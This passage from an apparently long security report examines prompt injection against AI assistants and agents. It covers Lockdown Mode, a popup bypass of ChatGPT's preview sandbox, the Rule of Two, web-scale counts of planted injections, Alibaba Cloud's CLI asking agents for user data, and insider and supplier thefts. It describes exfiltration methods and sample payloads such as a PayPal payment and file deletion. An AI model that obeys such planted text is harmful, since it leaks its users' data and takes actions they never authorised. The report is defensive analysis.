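In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only pages that OpenAI has already stored. If ChatGPT follows an injected instruction to visit an address containing a password, it can only look for that address among the stored pages, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The user loses access to recent pages and some search results.

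An injection can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI warns that it may make an answer wrong.

Connected apps are the largest remaining opening in company accounts, where administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. OpenAI advises against letting ChatGPT write anywhere an attacker might see. For example, an assistant that can post comments on a public GitHub project can leak data through them even if it can't load web pages. For personal accounts, Lockdown Mode itself blocks live access and write actions that conflict with its protections.

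Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may be able to read an AI developer's research code and cloud keys. Codex has separate settings that let developers turn off internet access or restrict it to certain domains and types of request. Allowing only requests that fetch pages wouldn't stop a leak, because an attacker can put the data in the web address. A list of permitted domains is better, although it has the weakness EchoLeak exploited.

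Willison approves of controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, but he infers from Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and that its other protections, including monitoring and checks on web addresses, apply whether or not it is on. Both can be right if few attackers are determined enough to target an ordinary user. A user can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and an attacker could use an injected answer to ask for this, perhaps by claiming that the document won't open otherwise.

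### The bypass through HTML previews

Later in 2026, the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview HTML web pages. Because such a page may contain a stranger's code, OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a restricted area of the browser that couldn't read ChatGPT's cookies or stored data. If the page tried to contact an outside server, ChatGPT asked the user for permission.

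Popups were an exception, as TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings allowed popups and let them run outside its restrictions. The researchers found a way to open a popup that ChatGPT didn't intercept, which let them send data out, show a fake login page or offer malicious software. The preview could come from a malicious prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat, and in the worst case the popup opened without a click.

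OpenAI has fixed the flaw on its servers. TechRadar's headline claims access to a user's entire chat history, but the article describes no theft on that scale and mentions no victims.

The mistake was outside the model. Lockdown Mode blocked live browsing, downloads and network requests from Canvas, but it didn't stop the browser from sending data by opening a window. Designers of such a mode have to find every feature that can contact the outside, including those that people don't usually think of as network features. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described an earlier example, in which the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had an unnoticed path to the public internet.

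CaMeL has the same weakness in principle, as Choi and colleagues found when a bug dropped its labels during their tests. But developers can fix a missing label or an overlooked popup.

### The Rule of Two applied to Cline's issue job

Meta's Rule of Two is a test for when an agent needs such controls. It requires supervision for any agent that processes untrusted input, can access private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate externally.

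The job in which Claude answered new issues for Cline had the first property because it read text from any GitHub user, and the third because it could run commands and write to issues. Its access to private data looked trivial, since it could read a public repository and held one key for Anthropic's models. A reviewer who considered that key too minor to count would have let the job run unsupervised.

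The job shared a cache with another job that held Cline's publishing credentials, so it had an indirect route to a very sensitive system. Someone who knows this and applies the rule will reach the right answer, which is to have a developer approve each issue or to remove one of the properties. The rule is simple to apply only after someone has traced everything the agent can reach.

In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems but reads only material from approved authors. Cline couldn't have adopted that restriction and still answered strangers' bug reports. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. It might first research a problem on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection when it opens internal files. An injection from the web would still be in its context, but couldn't make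 the agent send the files out.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports similar doubts from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance. Fogel said that the Rule of Two and the lethal trifecta help limit damage but are not complete defences, and that researchers had already shown attacks with only two of the properties present.

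### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and to limit those tools with software that doesn't rely on a language model. One simple way to do this is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant handling a stranger's email would then have only the powers the company would give that stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

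He also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Programmers described the attack in the 1990s, but websites spread faster than precautions, and a decade of breaches followed before better defaults made such attacks rare. Fogel also complained in June 2026 that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. He called injection an unsolved architectural problem, for much the same reason as David C. But he recommended monitoring and containment until models and the software around them can separate instructions from outside text, which leaves open the possibility of a future fix.

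OpenAI is more optimistic but still cautious. It calls prompt injection a challenging research problem and acknowledges that some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully addressed. It labels those features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the labels once security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use. OpenAI's August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), still tells companies to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid login doesn't show which actions somebody has authorised.

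Other people expect training to solve the problem. A security blogger who welcomed Meta's rule in November 2025 complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said injection could be fixed. The best evidence for their view is that newer models have done better on the same test, as Claude Opus 5 did compared with Opus 4.8. If that improvement continues, most users may never encounter a successful injection. Companies already give people access to valuable systems even though some of them will fall for a phishing email, so they needn't demand perfection from a model.

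The comparison with employees is imperfect because an attacker can often buy access to the same model and practise until an attack works, which he can't do with a copy of an employee. He can then use the attack against every company with a similar assistant. Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. Training a model against injections can also damage it. *SecOPD* examined 46 maths questions that a model answered correctly before such training and incorrectly afterwards. In 20 of them, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem, while only four were errors of reasoning.

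David C and OpenAI disagree partly because they mean different things by a fix. He means a guarantee, while OpenAI means a risk low enough for general use, so both could turn out to be right. CaMeL also complicates David C's comparison with SQL injection. Like a parameterised query, it keeps the user's command separate from outside text, so that text can't add steps to the plan. This works for tasks that a model can plan before reading the outside text. Other tasks, including most open-ended research and coding, have to rely on training.

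The acceptable risk depends on whether the company can undo the harm. A buyer can correct a wrong summary of a price list once he notices it, but an AI developer can't get a training recipe back after an assistant has sent it to a rival. An attack success rate that is acceptable for the buyer's assistant may therefore be far too high for an assistant that reads research notes.

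## How the route compares with others in recorded incidents

Tests show what a crafted input can do to a system, but they don't measure how often people use one to steal. Two searches of public web pages found thousands of instructions planted for AI systems, hardly any of which were designed to take data. In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, an employee copied documents without using a crafted input.

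### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and used its Gemini model to classify each passage as a real attempt at prompt injection or part of an article on the subject. People then reviewed the results. Most of the first matches were harmless, because security researchers quote these phrases in papers and blog posts.

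The genuine injections were mostly pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, promotion of the site's own business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One lured agents to a page that never stops sending text. A few tried to steal data, and several told an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Nearly all were crude. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

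Google repeated the search on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in archive size.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

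| What the text tries to do | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI agent | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
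| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 injections meant to steal data, nine targeted the developer's hidden instructions and four targeted other secrets. Another 157, counted under disruption, contained commands such as deleting a database.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Only 1.8% were in comments and other material from users, where an outsider would plant an injection to attack visitors to someone else's site. Much of what the researchers found therefore reflects a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software copies their pages. The dispute is at least a year old, since about two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

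Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of these texts by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received only the page's plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML code, probably because the code shows that the author hid the instruction. Small models given plain text did worst, at 8%. The HTML rate makes the models look somewhat more resistant than they were, because about a fifth of those runs ended in an error, mostly when the page was too long. The models also had no tools in this test, so a successful attack could do no more than produce a strange summary.

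### What a search for known phrases misses

Both searches relied on familiar wording, which partly explains why they found crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task, but many of the phrases they searched for do exactly that. The EchoLeak email addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI, so similar text on a web page could have escaped both searches. Agent data injection would be even harder to find, because the forged facts need not contain a command.

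Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, such as mailboxes and private code repositories. A website can show a malicious page to an AI agent and a harmless one to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound. It is a reasonable estimate of obvious injection on public pages, but it provides little evidence about targeted attacks on a company's assistant.

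Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a smaller collection that looks more threatening, made up of ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on websites. They included full instructions for paying $5,000 through PayPal, a command for a coding agent to delete files, and a request for a secret API key. Others were much milder, including an instruction for the model to credit a named consultant and recommend his services.

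Mayur Sewani, who did the research, argues that the exact amount and steps in the PayPal example show that it was meant as a real attack rather than a test. The example does describe a complete theft, but someone running an experiment could be just as specific, and the article reports no victim. The request for the API key included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking exercise, so its author may only have been practising.

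### Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data

An injection can also come from a company the user has good reason to trust. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned instructions meant for the AI agent running it (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026).

After about an hour of normal use, some of the developer's routine queries began returning about 7 KB of English text instead of an answer. The text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" and asked the agent for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, operating instructions and available tools. Answering his queries didn't require any of this information. He sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any other agent did.

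Alibaba Cloud confirmed the text was its own. The company said a user's frequent requests through an AI agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would have used the details only for security. It promised to stop sending such messages as prompts. The explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request with the tool's exact identifying string brought the text back. However, his earlier hour of heavy use may have caused his account or machine to be flagged.

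Neither web search could have found this injection, because Alibaba Cloud sent it privately in reply to a logged-in customer. The developer found it because he looked at what the tool had returned. If his agent had complied, the request would have been one of many entries in a long log of tool calls. An AI developer's agent could reveal something useful to a competitor by complying, since its task and instructions may describe unpublished research.

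### Why OWASP ranks the risk first

OWASP's latest Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in early August 2026, ranks prompt injection first for the third year running. OWASP (2026) says the list is the work of hundreds of security experts and includes new research on thousands of real incidents. But according to Coker (2026), OWASP concedes that prompt injection wouldn't be in the top ten if incidents alone decided the order.

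An article by the security company ReversingLabs explains the method. OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave these records a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners three-quarters. If OWASP put both on the same scale and took a weighted average, the result would be

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

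A risk that was 30 points ahead of injection in the incident record would then overtake it unless injection led the vote by more than ten points. The vote carries more weight than the incident record, but that alone doesn't guarantee that injection ranks higher, so practitioners must have placed it well ahead of risks with many more recorded incidents.

One explanation for the gap is that attackers have easier routes. Google points out that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable, since even a hijacked AI system often failed to carry out the harmful action. RAND's higher scores for social engineering are consistent with this explanation. Microsoft also provided some direct evidence when it reported that EchoLeak, which needed only an email, had affected no customers.

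Another explanation is that nobody notices these attacks. A hijacked assistant opens files with an employee's own permissions, so the logs can look like ordinary work. Even after the theft of Cline's credentials, nobody has published the crafted issue that would prove how the intruder got in. Databases may also record an attack as a supply-chain attack if it begins with text for a model and ends with a tampered package. Some known flaws may never reach the databases. Legit Security's account of CamoLeak, for example, gives no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

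OWASP offers a third explanation, that "teams fight injection hard" and so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, similarly told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that defences are working. This is difficult to test with incident records, because effective defences and uninterested attackers would both result in few incidents.

The web searches help a little in explaining the record, because a good defence reduces successful attacks but doesn't remove the planted text. If many criminals were trying to steal data this way and failing, Google and Khodayari's team should have found more than a handful of attempts. On public web pages, then, attackers' lack of interest explains the record better than good defences do. Nobody has comparable data on email and private repositories, where the more dangerous attacks would happen, and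 many attacks there could still be going undetected.

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. That may be true of professional researchers who break defences, but it doesn't fit the crude attack text found on the web, or the fact that the same set of attacks succeeds less often against the newest Claude models.

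### An engineer with access to Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He then downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

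The documents covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work as one machine, and a custom network card that connects them. The Justice Department doesn't mention model weights. Meanwhile, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

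A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

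Ding needed a job with access to the documents and somewhere to put them. At 3 KB of text a page, 2,000 pages come to about 6 MB, or less than 20 KB a day over eleven months, although diagrams would add to that. RAND's limits on outgoing data would not stop a theft this small.

The evidence against him also shows why an insider is easier to identify than an injection. Investigators had his job talks, his presentations to investors and his application to a Chinese government recruitment programme. NDTV Profit cites a report that he had an intern use his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was pitching his company in China. An assistant following hidden text leaves no such evidence of motive, and the employee whose account it uses may know nothing about the theft.

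### A supplier that held AI developers' data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had added code to LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys. The code was discovered and removed within hours, but Mercor said it had already affected thousands of companies.

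Lapsus$, a gang that hacks and extorts companies, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer questions about these claims. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though security researchers think TeamPCP had begun to work with the gang.

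It remains unconfirmed whether any AI developer lost secrets. Nolan cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) goes further and says that the attack exposed training methods, though it hedges their importance with "may be". It also reports investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) credits WIRED with the news of Meta's pause. The pause shows that Meta took the possibility seriously, but a careful customer would pause work even before it knew what had been taken.

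The questions and answers that an AI company orders from experts can reveal which skills it wants its next model to have and how it plans to teach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to protect this kind of insight, but a supplier may keep it outside all of the developer's defences. A company could divide its research into strict compartments and still have part of it leak through a supplier such as Mercor.

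### What each attacker needed

The Google and Mercor cases can be set beside three others from earlier sections.

| Route | Organisation | What the attacker took or could have taken | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Google | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and the software that runs them | A job with access and a personal cloud account |
| Supplier's software | Mercor | Up to 4 TB, according to Lapsus$ | Credentials collected by a tampered library, probably, and further steps that aren't public |
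| Exposure by mistake | Microsoft, 2023 | 38 TB of confidential data | A token with overly broad permissions |
| Text that a model reads | Cline | Publishing credentials | A GitHub account and a crafted issue title, if the intruder used that route |
| File that ordinary software reads | Hugging Face | Five customer datasets and internal credentials | The ability to upload a dataset |

The 38 TB at Microsoft is the amount exposed, which may be more than anyone took. These five cases can't be used to estimate how common each route is, because they are only examples and the victims differ greatly in size and in what they hold.

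The incidents do show a difference in where attackers start. Ding spent three years at Google before he began copying documents, and TeamPCP first had to get its code into a widely used library. Anybody can open a GitHub account or upload a dataset in a few minutes, so crafted inputs appeal to attackers without inside access, even if each attempt is more likely to fail. Attackers who used them in these cases mostly reached credentials and data about tests, whereas Ding took exactly the documents he wanted because he knew where they were.

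Nobody in these five cases is known to have taken a frontier model's weights, but that is weak evidence about whether anyone has done so elsewhere, through a crafted input or otherwise. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, or may notice and choose not to disclose it. Vulnerability databases wouldn't show whether it has happened, because they record flaws in products, not thefts from particular companies.

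### How more capable agents change the attacker's sums

If attackers have mostly ignored injection because it didn't pay, the record could change quickly. An attempt is worth making when

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of what the attacker gets and *C* the cost of trying. Suppose it costs $20 to plant a text and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The attack then pays only if a success is worth more than $20,000. A chatbot that summarises web pages has nothing worth that much, but a coding agent with the keys to a company's cloud storage might. If automation cut the cost to $2, a prize of just over $2,000 would be enough.

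Google expects both changes. AI systems can now do more, which makes them better targets, and attackers have begun to automate their own work with agents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when OWASP first compiled its list, most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that by 2026 agents with lasting memory, tools and file access had become normal. OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

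*V* is especially high at an AI developer, where agents may work directly on research secrets. If an engineer like Ding gives an agent his own permissions, an attacker who hijacks it can reach the documents he can without getting a job at the company. The attacker still has to find the right files and get them out, but the agent can do the searching.

Security specialists disagree about how to respond. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth argues in the ReversingLabs article that developers should focus less on protecting the model's inputs and more on limiting what its credentials can access and how long they last. A hijacked agent that can reach one record does far less damage than one that can reach the whole database. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize worries that companies will take this as a reason to add endless approval steps. He says an agent behaves differently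 each time it runs, so nobody can approve everything it does in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system correct itself.

Maccherone's approach suits mistakes that a company can reverse, such as a faulty change to its code, but it is less suitable for secrets. Ding made his last upload in the spring of 2023, and Google's designs had long been on his own computer when a jury convicted him almost three years later.
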